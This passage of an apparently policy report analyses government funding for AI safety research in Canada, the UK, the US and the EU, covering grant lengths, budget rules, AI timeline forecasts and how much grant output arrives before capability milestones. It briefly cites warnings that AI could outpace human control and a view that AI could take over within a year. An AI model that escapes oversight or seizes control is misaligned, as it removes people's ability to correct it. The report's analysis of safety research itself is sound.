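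CIFAR probably has plenty of money left. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) gives a total of $2.4 million for 12 projects in 2025. Adding the first year of the Alignment Project awards and the second Catalyst round brings the total to about $4.2 million by March 2026. That is less than a sixth of the $27 million, although nearly a third of the agreement's term had passed. CIFAR also has to pay for staff and meetings, and some of the remainder may go to Canada's national AI institutes, so the sum available for grants is unknown. But CIFAR could have afforded longer grants in its first year, when there was still time for a project of three or even four years.

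More funding may follow. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* includes $50 million to expand the safety institute's work on emerging risks, technical research and model evaluations. The commitment doesn't specify how much will go to outside researchers.

### A much larger sum for one organization

In September 2026 the Canadian government made a far bigger investment in AI safety research outside CIFAR's program, committing $150 million to LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit. Germany is adding €100 million (Yoon, 2026, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*). LawZero (2026) describes the total as a commitment of up to $300 million to develop a fundamentally new form of advanced AI.

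Canada's share is more than five times the value of the whole CIFAR agreement and 1,500 times Bengio's Catalyst grant of June 2025. That grant was for work very close to LawZero's. Bengio proposed to train AI to explain why people say what they say, and hoped this would produce a monitor for AI agents. In 15 months, the same general idea went from a one-year trial to receiving one of the largest public investments in AI safety anywhere. The grant deserves little credit for that investment, since Bengio was already one of the most prominent AI researchers in the world.

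Funding one organization on this scale avoids most of the problems of short grants. LawZero can offer people permanent jobs, buy computing in bulk and try again when an experiment fails. It can also take an idea from theory to a large working system without waiting for another funder at each stage. The disadvantage is that if Scientist AI turns out to be impractical, most of Canada's spending on AI safety research will have gone into one unsuccessful approach. Grants to dozens of teams would be a useful hedge against this, but at present they are tiny by comparison.

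### The European Union and the Asia-Pacific

Germany's contribution to LawZero comes from national rather than EU funds. The European Union funds research mainly through Horizon Europe, which runs from 2021 to 2027 and includes calls on trustworthy AI. Unlike the other funders, the EU has a legal limit on how long it can take to award a grant. The regulation that set up Horizon Europe gives officials five months from the application deadline to tell applicants the outcome, and eight months from the deadline to sign the grants. These limits have exceptions, for instance when a project needs an ethics or security review.

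Eight months is longer than the Alignment Project's whole planned schedule, and the legal limit doesn't include the time for writing proposals. If a call stays open for four months and officials then take the full eight, a year passes between the opening of the call and the signature. The limit is generous partly because most Horizon Europe projects need at least three organizations from three different countries, which have to agree on budgets and on who owns the results. The wait is reasonable for a large project that needs partners across Europe, but it would poorly suit a single team that wants to test an idea on current models, because the models would probably be out of date before the work began.

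The AI safety institutes of Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea belong to the same international network as Canada's. Much of the network's shared work doesn't involve grants. Canada and Australia lead its research on AI-generated content, for which they published an agenda in July 2025. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* also lists a memorandum of understanding on AI safety between the two countries. Singapore and the UK lead joint tests of how models behave in different languages, to which Canada contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu.

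Projects like these have no call for proposals, award length or grant size to compare with CIFAR's. The institutes that run the tests also use the results, so the payoff can come very quickly. But these projects can't easily replace grants. An institute's own staff can find out that a model is less safe in Telugu than in English, but developing a new way to train models usually takes researchers who can work on it for years.

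### The Canadian grants compared

CIFAR has published few start dates, so for three of the four calls the table gives the time from when the call opened to when the winners were announced.

| Grants | Call opened | Time to award | Award length | Size | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst Projects, first round | January 30, 2025 | 18 weeks to announcement | 1 year | $100,000 | Fundamental and applied research on AI safety |
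| Solution Networks | March 4, 2025 | 37 weeks to announcement | 2 years | $700,000 | Tools that address pressing safety problems |
| Alignment Project awards | July 30, 2025 | 29 weeks to announcement | 1 year, possibly 2 | $165,000 for the first year | Advanced AI that stays safe, secure and beneficial |
| Catalyst Projects, second round | October 3, 2025 | Up to 26 weeks to start | Up to 2 years | Up to $70,000 a year | Research on the social, ethical and governance side of AI safety |

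## How annual budgets and changes of policy alter a program's horizon

CIFAR knows that it can make grants until March 2029, but many public funders can't be sure of their budgets that far ahead. They promise researchers two to four years of work but receive their own money in shorter installments. A new government may also change a program's purpose or break up the department that pays for it.

### What counts as spending

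The US and the UK both budget by the year, but their rules favor different kinds of grant. A US agency counts its appropriation as used once it commits the money, even if the grantee will take years to spend it. In the UK, a grant normally counts against the budget of the year when the grantee does the work, and a department can carry unspent money forward only within Treasury limits.

In an invented example, an American agency has $6 million for one financial year and a British agency has £6 million. Each approves 12 four-year grants of 500,000, and the work starts three and a half months before the year ends. The American agency uses its whole budget when it signs the grants. The British agency uses only about £440,000, the cost of the work done by March 31. It may lose much of the other £5.6 million, and it has to pay for the remaining work from later budgets that Parliament hasn't approved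 yet. To use this year's money, it does better to fund large projects that finish in a few months. AISI's original advice of 4 to 6 months for the Alignment Project would fit that approach.

The American rule makes long grants easy but encourages a rush to sign them before the fiscal year ends. Of the four SLES awards with known dates, three started on October 1, the first day of a fiscal year, so officials may well have committed the money in the last weeks of the previous one. Congress usually gives NSF two years to commit its research money, which makes the rush milder than at an agency that gets only one year.

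NSF can also pay for a long grant in installments. With a standard grant, it commits the money for every year at the start. With a continuing grant, it commits the first installment and intends to pay the rest if later appropriations allow. The difference matters most when a budget falls. Suppose a program with $10 million a year supports 40 continuing grants, each lasting four years and costing $250,000 a year, with ten ending each year. If Congress halves the budget, the 30 grants still running need $7.5 million and the program has $5 million. It has to stop ten and can't start any new ones. If it had made ten standard grants of $1 million each year instead, the running grants would already be fully funded and it could still start five more.

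Standard grants are better for a researcher who needs four years. But a new program with $10 million can announce either 40 continuing grants or ten standard ones in its first year, so anyone who wants an impressive launch has a reason to pay in installments.

Multi-year settlements reduce the problem. Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance and Liz Kendall leave DSIT roles in reshuffle* puts the UK's public research budget for 2026 to 2030 at a record £86 billion, including £38.6 billion for UKRI. With four years of funding planned, UKRI can comfortably promise a two-year award like the one at King's College London. This advantage shrinks as the settlement runs out, as it does for CIFAR, and ministers can also change a settlement. Vallance, the science minister who secured this one, left his post in the first year it covered.

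A one-off fund, such as a donation from a company or a foundation, may not have to be spent by the end of a financial year. It can support a grant of any length, but once the money runs out, someone has to raise more before another round of grants.

| Kind of money | Easiest grant to offer | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget, counted as the work happens | A few months | Money lapses if projects start late |
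| Annual budget, counted at signature | Several years | A rush to sign before the year ends |
| Multi-year settlement | Up to the number of years left | Grants get shorter toward the end |
| One-off fund | Any length | Nothing for the next round |

The Alignment Project drew on at least three of these at once, which may be one reason its advice on length was confusing.

### The Alignment Project round that did not open

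When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the first awards in February 2026, it said that a second round would open that summer. Cummings (2026) repeated the plan in March in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* and expected grants of the same size as before. By August, the project's home page described a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, without giving a reason. AISI does expect to run "further academic grant programs", but it doesn't say when or on what subjects.

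The simplest explanation is a lack of money. If AISI and its partners awarded over £27 million in the first round, they committed all the funding they had announced, and a second round needed new contributions from governments, companies and charities, each with its own budget. Some partners may have wanted to see results from the first 60 projects before paying for more.

Andy Burnham became prime minister that July, and on July 22 he abolished DSIT, AISI's parent ministry. According to the government fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, while most of DSIT's work on science and innovation went to an enlarged business department. In a letter quoted in Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*, two industry groups had warned Burnham before he took office that breaking up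 DSIT would slow down AISI and UKRI.

In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Dunlop estimates that reorganizations like this can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included. She calls abolishing DSIT a mistake, partly because the department had only just recovered from the disruption of its creation in 2023. DSIT lasted a little over three years, less than the length of a four-year grant. Its abolition began about five months after the ELLIS Institute's two-year award was announced. Another department normally takes over the duty to pay, but the officials who know the project may not move too.

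It is unclear whether the reorganization contributed to the missing round, because AISI may have dropped its plans before July. But politics probably caused much of the five-month wait for the Systemic Safety Grants in 2024. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, called a general election the week AISI announced the grants. British officials avoid launching new programs during a campaign, and AISI opened the call under the new government after Sunak lost that July.

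A missing round also lengthens the wait before the payoff horizon begins. Researchers don't have their ideas on opening day. If calls come every 12 months, someone who has an idea on a random day waits six months on average for the next one. Irregular calls make the average wait longer even if there are just as many of them, because more ideas arrive during the long gaps. When the gaps have lengths *T*, the average wait is

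*E[T²] / (2E[T])*

where *E* means the average. If the gaps alternate between 6 and 18 months, the average gap is still 12 months, but the average wait rises to 7.5.

The wait for the Alignment Project is already much longer than that. A researcher who had an idea the day after the first deadline, September 10, 2025, could have applied in the summer of 2026 and, if the second round had taken seven months from call to start, begun work in about February 2027. If the next call opens in January 2027 and the round is equally fast, she will start in August 2027, almost two years after she had the idea. By then she may well have moved on to a question that someone else would fund.

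### An extra £120 million for AISI

The institute itself had political support. On October 24, 2026, HM Treasury promised AISI an additional £120 million as part of the coming budget (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). That is about a fifth of a package of around £600 million, most of it for defending against health and security threats from AI (Reuters, *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, 2026).

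In the Treasury's broad description, AISI is to keep the UK at the forefront of understanding what AI can do and what risks it poses, by testing new systems, doing research and developing technical standards. The announcement sets aside money for other subjects, including a £25 million challenge fund for companies and researchers working on AI and cybersecurity, but none for outside alignment research. The term "research" could still cover grants to universities.

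In its description, the Treasury doesn't give a period for the £120 million either, although it promises £10 million "per year" for studying how AI will affect jobs. The period makes a big difference to what AISI can afford. Another round as large as the first would take less than a quarter of the £120 million. If the money has to last four years, that round would use up 90% of one year's share, and AISI also wants to spend the same money on a lot of testing.

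Spending the money inside the institute would not necessarily delay the payoff, because AISI's staff can start on a new question the day after somebody thinks of it, without a call for proposals, a review panel or a contract. But they can't cover all the disciplines in the project's agenda, and a complexity theorist who wants to keep her university job is unlikely to join the civil service.

Some people would like AISI to leave grants to others. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), published in November, describes the technical staff as AISI's most important asset and gives becoming a research funder as an example of how AISI might overstretch them. The wording is odd, because AISI had already run three funds by then, but the worry is reasonable. In the Alignment Project, AISI's experts read hundreds of applications and then sponsored shortlisted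 teams for four weeks, time they could have spent testing models. But a general funder like UKRI has few people who could give a newcomer to alignment that kind of help.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also write that AISI's main activity, testing new models, is fragile. The institute has no legal power to see the models and depends on the goodwill of AI companies. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked the companies to withhold models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and AISI's access returned only after 17 days. AISI therefore has a good reason to spend its money on keeping its place in testing, which a two-year grant for a theorem doesn't help it do.

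### The letter of November 2026

Five weeks after the Treasury's announcement, AISI's directors wrote to Burnham, and the next day he quoted their letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), to a committee of MPs. In the passages transcribed by one of those MPs in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the directors write that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They say it is highly uncertain how far this will go and whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. They conclude, again stressing their uncertainty, that on the current course AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it.

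*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a third passage, in which AISI's directors wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for much more capable systems. This is a strong case for funding alignment research, but AISI's alignment fund did not reopen that year.

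None of these three passages contains a request for money. Burnham responded with four principles for an international agreement: human control of AI, transparency from developers, independent verification by outside experts, and maximizing the benefits. Verification would give evaluators like AISI's more work, but none of the principles commits a government to fund research. He hopes to secure the agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. He also accepted that the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit that November.

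The disruption from July was still visible when AISI posted the letter online. The page described the institute as part of DSIT, four months after Burnham had moved it to the Cabinet Office.

### Terminations, a shutdown and a threatened cut in the United States

A change of government delayed new grants in the UK, and in the US it also ended grants that were already running. NSF cancelled review panels in late January 2025 while it checked its work against the new administration's executive orders. In April it began terminating grants that no longer matched its priorities, and it ended more than 1,500 over the following months. Many of them concerned diversity or education. The new priorities also ruled out research on combating misinformation if NSF thought the results could be used to restrict protected speech. An American team studying false information online could therefore lose its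 funding in the same months that CIFAR was choosing such projects in Canada.

Two of the first 11 SLES awards included universities in direct conflict with the administration. NSF terminated grants across Harvard in May 2025 and suspended about 300 at UCLA that summer. Federal judges ruled against the government in both cases, within weeks for UCLA and after about four months for Harvard. It is unclear whether the SLES teams lost any money in the meantime. A four-month gap is only a twelfth of a four-year grant, but a postdoc whose salary stops may take another job, and the project then has to recruit a replacement.

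The next delay came when Congress did not pass a budget for fiscal year 2026 in time, and much of the federal government closed from October 1 to November 12, 2025. NSF could not make new awards or run its usual review panels. The closure lasted 43 days, almost a quarter of the six months NSF allows itself for a decision, and the real delay was probably longer because staff had to find new dates for dozens of busy reviewers. Researchers who already had grants could mostly continue, as long as they needed nothing from NSF's staff, so the shutdown delayed new awards much more than research in progress. SLES was lucky that its second group of projects had started exactly a year before the shutdown began.

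A proposed budget cut can delay grants even if Congress rejects it. The White House asked Congress to reduce NSF's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress gave it $8.75 billion in January 2026, a cut of roughly 3%, but for more than seven months NSF's program officers did not know which budget to plan for. An officer who plans for $9 billion and receives $3.9 billion may have to break promises to researchers, so it is safer to wait for the final budget before making grants.

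Late budgets are a particular problem for new programs. When Congress misses its deadline, it normally passes a temporary budget that lets agencies continue existing programs but not start new ones. The fall of 2025 was therefore a bad time to propose a successor to SLES, or to launch the program on interpretability and control that the White House had proposed in July.

### New names and new mandates

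In 2025, three governments changed how they talked about AI safety, often more than they changed what they funded.

The UK changed its policy first, in February 2025, when it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and said it would concentrate on crime and national security rather than on bias or freedom of speech. The new focus still left plenty of room for alignment research, because the minister responsible, Peter Kyle, told Parliament in *Letter AI Security Institute* that the risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people who misuse them. AISI launched the Alignment Project, its largest fund, less than six months after the change of name.

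Researchers who studied AI's effects on society had more reason to worry. The Systemic Safety Grants, which were supposed to lead to larger awards, were due to start nine days before AISI changed its name. The next fund AISI opened, in March, had the same upper limit, and DSIT (2025) described its purpose as supporting "clear, tangible security solutions". A team in its second month of work on how chatbots affect schools, for example, would have found that the obvious next source of money was now meant for a different kind of research.

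In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This had little direct effect on grants, because NSF was the main public funder of university research on AI safety. A month later, the White House still made the center a partner in its proposed safety research program.

In Canada, Mark Carney's government took office in March 2025 and made AI adoption a priority. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on economic benefits. CIFAR had opened its first call under Justin Trudeau, and under Carney it still announced more winners than it had planned. The directors' economic case for safety probably helped, as did CIFAR's long agreement with the ministry. CIFAR's later calls leaned further toward practical tools, consistent with the government's interest in adoption.

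In both the UK and Canada, a new mandate mostly changed the next call for proposals and left existing grants alone. This favors longer awards, since a team with three years of signed funding can finish its work even if ministers change policy. But the American terminations show that a long grant protects a team only if the government can't easily cancel it.

### Fast starts and slow checks

Governments can act quickly on AI when a leader takes a personal interest. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI to a meeting in 2023 between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced the institute that November, in less time than most research councils would need to run a single call for proposals.

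The institute has also survived two changes of prime minister, including one that changed the governing party. Burnham, the Labour prime minister, told MPs that Sunak, a Conservative, deserved credit for founding it. The senior staff have changed less than the ministers. Jade Leung was AISI's chief technology officer and advised Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, on AI. In September 2026 she became AISI's vice-chair and a security adviser to Burnham's new AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). This continuity can save months, because new ministers can learn the subject from people who already know it.

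Speed can make it harder to check where public money goes. When Parliament created ARIA, one of the Alignment Project's funders, it exempted the agency from freedom of information law and normal procurement rules so it could take risks and move fast. In 2026 ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, accepted a senior lobbying job at Anthropic and intended to stay at ARIA. Chi Onwurah, chair of the parliamentary science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest. In her letter to the AI minister, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what assessment the government made before agreeing to it, and what prevents valuable information about ARIA's projects from reaching Anthropic. The company also helps to fund the Alignment Project. There is no sign that this influenced any award, but a fund that takes money from AI companies to study AI safety needs to be able to answer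 such questions. Written criteria and independent panels make the fund slower, but they are a large part of the answer.

Procedure can also protect researchers. The UCLA grants were restored so quickly because American law requires agencies to give proper reasons for their decisions, and a judge found that NSF probably hadn't. The same body of law requires officials to document every award, which takes time. Without such requirements, a government could approve a four-year grant faster, but it could probably cancel it faster too.

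But much of the delay in 2025 and 2026 had nothing to do with accountability. Closing offices for six weeks did not improve the review of proposals, and moving AISI between departments did not make its grants fairer. A government could avoid much of this delay without weakening its checks, for example by setting aside several years of grant money at the start and publishing the dates of future calls. Researchers would still have to wait for the review panel, but they would know when it would meet.

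## When the results would arrive under current AI forecasts

Even with a published calendar of funding calls, researchers would not know whether their results would arrive before developers build AI systems far more capable than today's. Current forecasts for such systems range from 2027 to the middle of the century.

### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

One of the earliest dates comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the "AI 2027" scenario. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), published on November 10, 2026, forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This milestone is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will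 be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was a report on Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, they inferred that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November. They then projected the date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027, and extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.

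The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May 2026, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, when AI would outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The experts gave a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. These dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the date by which the experts gave a 50% chance would move to the late 2050s.

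Other forecasts fall in between. In February 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody had come close by the end of 2028.

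| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Metaculus users, quoted by 80,000 Hours | AGI, defined by four conditions | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
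| Superforecasters polled by the Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than most professionals in every non-physical occupation | Median of 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute | The same | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

### Why the dates are so far apart

The gap comes partly from different definitions. A superhuman AI researcher has to be good at only one kind of work and may exist only inside one company. The institute's panel was forecasting a commercial product that can do almost any office job at a reasonable price. The institute also asked when most of the panelists would agree that such a product exists, and they might not agree until well after its launch. So a forecaster could consistently expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 and to reach the panel's milestone 20 years later.

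Whether that is plausible depends on what happens between the two events. Lifland and his colleagues expect the gap to be short because they think AI that is better at research can quickly build AI that is better at everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that people with long timelines usually dispute this step. They think progress in other fields will have to wait for data that nobody can collect quickly. METR studied only AI research, so its report can't resolve this disagreement. Tadepalli also suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as help from AI does.

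But definitions explain only part of the gap. AI that beats top experts at virtually everything is at least as hard to achieve as the panel's milestone, apart from the price limit and the vote. Lifland and his colleagues give such AI at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028. The panel's experts give their milestone only about a 20% chance before 2040, after allowing for the possibility that it never happens this century, so at least one group must be badly wrong.

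Recent experience favors the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts had underestimated it less, while company leaders had mostly overestimated it slightly. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of these in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also reports that AI scored higher on benchmarks than most of its panel had expected.

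Forecasters can be wrong about benchmarks and still right about jobs, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that some people have long timelines because they consider benchmarks a poor measure of progress, not because they expect low scores. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have had large effects on GDP or employment by now. This success counts in the panel's favor because its milestone is about AI doing people's jobs.

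The forecasts also change quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that members of the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change in August, but the sharp revision came less than three months later. These changes all fell within about the length of a two-year grant, so a funder that matches its awards to today's forecast may well find that forecast out of date before the work is finished.

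### How much of a grant arrives in time

Suppose that a grant produces results at an even rate and that every result takes equally long to reach AI developers. The share of the grant's output that they can use before a milestone is

*share = (M − D) / L*

where *M* is the number of months from the start of the grant to the milestone, *D* is the time to use in months, and *L* is the award length in months. A negative answer counts as 0, and an answer above 1 counts as 1.

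If a call opens in January 2027 and the first award takes seven months, as in the first round of SLES and probably at King's College London, work starts on August 1, 2027. A milestone in January 2029 would come 17 months later (*M* = 17). With a six-month delay, only the first 11 months of work produce results by then. A 48-month award therefore delivers 23% of its output in time (11/48), and a 12-month award delivers 92% (11/12).

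| Milestone | 48-month award | 12-month award |
|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 0% | 0% |
| January 2029 | 23% | 92% |
| January 2047 | 100% | 100% |

To get any results before the 2028 milestone, the funder would have to start the grant before July 2027, however short the award. If the milestone comes in 2047, both the 12-month and 48-month awards finish many years earlier. The choice between them matters only if the milestone falls between February 2028 and February 2032. Metaculus users put about a quarter of their probability between 2029 and 2033, so the choice matters a fair amount under their forecast and much less under that of the panel's experts.

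A team of five does the same 11 months of useful work before January 2029 whether its award lasts one year or four. The one-year award has the higher figure, 92%, because the funder spends the money faster. If a £1.2 million grant lasts 48 months, the team spends £25,000 a month, and £275,000 of its work arrives in time. If the grant lasts 12 months, the team spends £100,000 a month and £1.1 million of its work arrives in time, but only if it can find and manage four times as many people. A funder that cuts its awards from four years to one without increasing the monthly budget gains nothing before January 2029.

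### The awards already running

Most of the existing awards would deliver much of their work in time even if the milestone comes in January 2028. With the same six-month delay, work counts if teams finish it by the end of June 2027. That covers 94% of Arizona State's four-year SLES award and 92% of the awards at Purdue and Georgia Tech. The share is 67% for the project at King's, if its grant began in March 2026, and 56% for a researcher who arrived there that September. It is about 79% for Canada's Solution Networks and about 63% for the two-year Catalyst Projects. By January 2029, all of these awards would have delivered all their results.

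The longest awards have the highest shares because NSF started them two or three years before the others. Their higher shares don't mean NSF's money will do the most good, since most SLES research is about machines, while the forecasts are about AI that can do intellectual work.

Results from new awards would arrive later. The next table covers hypothetical calls opening on January 1, 2027, and assumes each funder works at a speed it has previously planned, achieved or promised. The award length for the EU is an assumption, as is a deadline four months after the call opens. Canada's award is limited to 21 months because CIFAR's agreement with the government ends in March 2029.

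| Call | Work starts | Award length | Usable before January 2028 | Usable before January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, on AISI's planned schedule | Mid-May 2027 | 6 months | 25% | 100% |
| UK, on AISI's planned schedule | Mid-May 2027 | 24 months | 6% | 56% |
| UK, at the likely pace of the King's project | August 2027 | 24 months | 0% | 46% |
| Canada, at the pace of the second Catalyst round | July 2027 | 21 months | 0% | 57% |
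| NSF, at the pace of the first SLES round | August 2027 | 48 months | 0% | 23% |
| EU, at the legal limit | January 2028 | 36 months | 0% | 17% |

Only AISI's planned schedule delivers anything before January 2028, and at least some of AISI's awards seem to have started later than planned. The EU does worst, partly because a year passes before the work begins. If the milestone came in 2033 or later, every award in the table would deliver all its output in time, so these differences in speed would hardly matter.

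### Combining the dates

A funder has to decide before it knows which forecast is right, but it can give each date a weight and take the average. The weights must all be for the same event, such as AI that can replace the best human AI researchers. The weights below are invented to show how the answer changes with a person's views, and are not a forecast.

| Weights on 2028, 2029 and 2047 | 48 months, August start | 12 months, August start | 12 months, May start |
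|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 56% | 73% | 79% |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 25% | 38% | 50% |
| 5%, 5%, 90% | 91% | 95% | 96% |

These delays matter little to someone who assigns 90% probability to 2047. For someone who assigns 60% to 2028, cutting the award from 48 months to 12 raises the average by about 14 percentage points, and starting the shorter award three months sooner, through faster review and contracting, adds another 12. Getting developers to adopt results three months sooner would help exactly as much as the earlier start, because the formula subtracts *D* from *M*.

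### Results that come all at once

Research teams don't produce results at a constant rate. If a team spends its first six months hiring and setting up, with no results, and then produces them at an even rate, the share of its results usable before January 2029 falls from 23% to 12% for the 48-month award and from 92% to 83% for the 12-month one.

The formula is even less suitable for a project with a single result. If a mathematician finishes her proof in the last month of a 12-month grant, it comes a month too late for the January 2029 milestone, so the share is 0%, not the 92% the formula gives. The share is better understood here as a probability. If the proof is equally likely to come in any month of the grant, there is a 92% chance that developers can use it in time. A proof that needs at least two years of work would have no chance of being used in time under any award that starts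 in August 2027.

Results may also come in bursts after new models appear. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* compares two views. On the first, safety research clusters around the release of more capable models and happens mostly inside the companies that make them. On the second, safety research follows new capabilities after long and variable lags, and academics and nonprofits make important discoveries on models that are years behind the best. University teams, which often have to use older models, can contribute much more if the second view is correct. If the first is correct, a grant's output will depend heavily on which models come out during the award and whether the team can access them.

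### A milestone is not a deadline

The calculation treats all work that arrives after the milestone as worthless, which is much too strict. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach, modeling safety research as adding to a stock of knowledge that makes AI less dangerous at every later level of capability. A late result would then still help with all later systems. This is an assumption, not a finding, and it doesn't fit research that goes out of date quickly.

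There may also be some time left after the first milestone. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the "takeoff period" between AI that can replace a company's software engineers and AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), published forecasts of this period's length have medians of 9 to 18 months. Each forecast also gives a 10% chance that the period will be much longer, lasting more than 3.6 years in one forecast and more than 15.5 years in another.

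If the period begins in January 2029 and research is useful until it ends, a nine-month period would raise the share of results the 48-month award delivers in time from 23% to 42%, and an 18-month period would raise it to 60%. The 12-month award would deliver all its results in either case. If the period begins in January 2028 and lasts nine months, the 48-month award would deliver 17% of its results and the 12-month award 67%. Without those nine months, neither would deliver any in time. A superhuman AI researcher would arrive partway through the period, so anyone who counts from that event should add less time.

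The most important date is probably what Mowshowitz calls the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. It could come well after the first superhuman AI researcher, or never. He reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. If that happened, a grant from a January 2027 call would probably not help. But Christiano also wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. A one-year pause would add 12 months to *M*, because it would delay the milestone while alignment researchers kept working. The forecast of 2027 by Lifland and his colleagues also assumes no substantial slowdown.

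### How long safety results take to reach deployed models

The six-month delay is a guess, because nobody appears to have measured how long a typical safety result takes to get from a paper into a publicly available AI model.

For evaluations, the delay can be very short. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes alignment tests that the institute ran on three Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.5 before its release. AISI could therefore tell the company about problems before customers had the model. But AISI designed the tests itself and was already working with Anthropic. A university team with an equally good test would first have to persuade AISI or a developer to run it.

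Debate is at the other extreme, with no documented production use eight years after researchers proposed it. New training methods probably fall in between, because a company has to check that a method works at full scale and then wait for its next training run.

The spread of AI products is a rough guide to how quickly an alignment method might be adopted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that most software developers had adopted coding assistants within one to four years of release. Medical AI that matches doctors in research settings often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and the training of doctors. An alignment method could spread faster than either, since only a handful of companies need to adopt it. It could also spread more slowly, because it may make a model more expensive without making it more attractive to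 customers, whereas programmers had an obvious reason to want coding assistants. The medical figure is perhaps a better guide to the SLES projects on cars and aircraft, where manufacturers also have to satisfy regulators.

Companies may also adopt the results unevenly. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post, argues that AI companies keep some of their safety research to themselves. Other companies may then proceed without those techniques or waste time redeveloping them. Researchers with public grants usually publish, which avoids this problem, but companies can still ignore published methods.

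Of the 11 Alignment Project projects sorted earlier, three should give results that developers or evaluators can use right away, five need engineering and three are foundational. Suppose a new round has the same mix, with no delay for the first group, a 12-month delay for the second and more than 17 months for the third. If the round started in August 2027 and the milestone came in January 2029, 12-month awards would deliver an average of 46% of their output in time, half the earlier figure. The average for 48-month awards would fall from 23% to 14%. If developers never adopted the foundational work, neither kind of award would deliver more than 73% of its output, even with a milestone in 2047.

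## Whether governments should fund quick or slow alignment research

In the arrival calculation, a month of work on a quick test has the same value as a month on a theorem. People who favor slow research reject that assumption. They expect a few deep results to be worth far more than many shallow ones, and they doubt that AI companies will pay for the deep ones.

### The case for slow research

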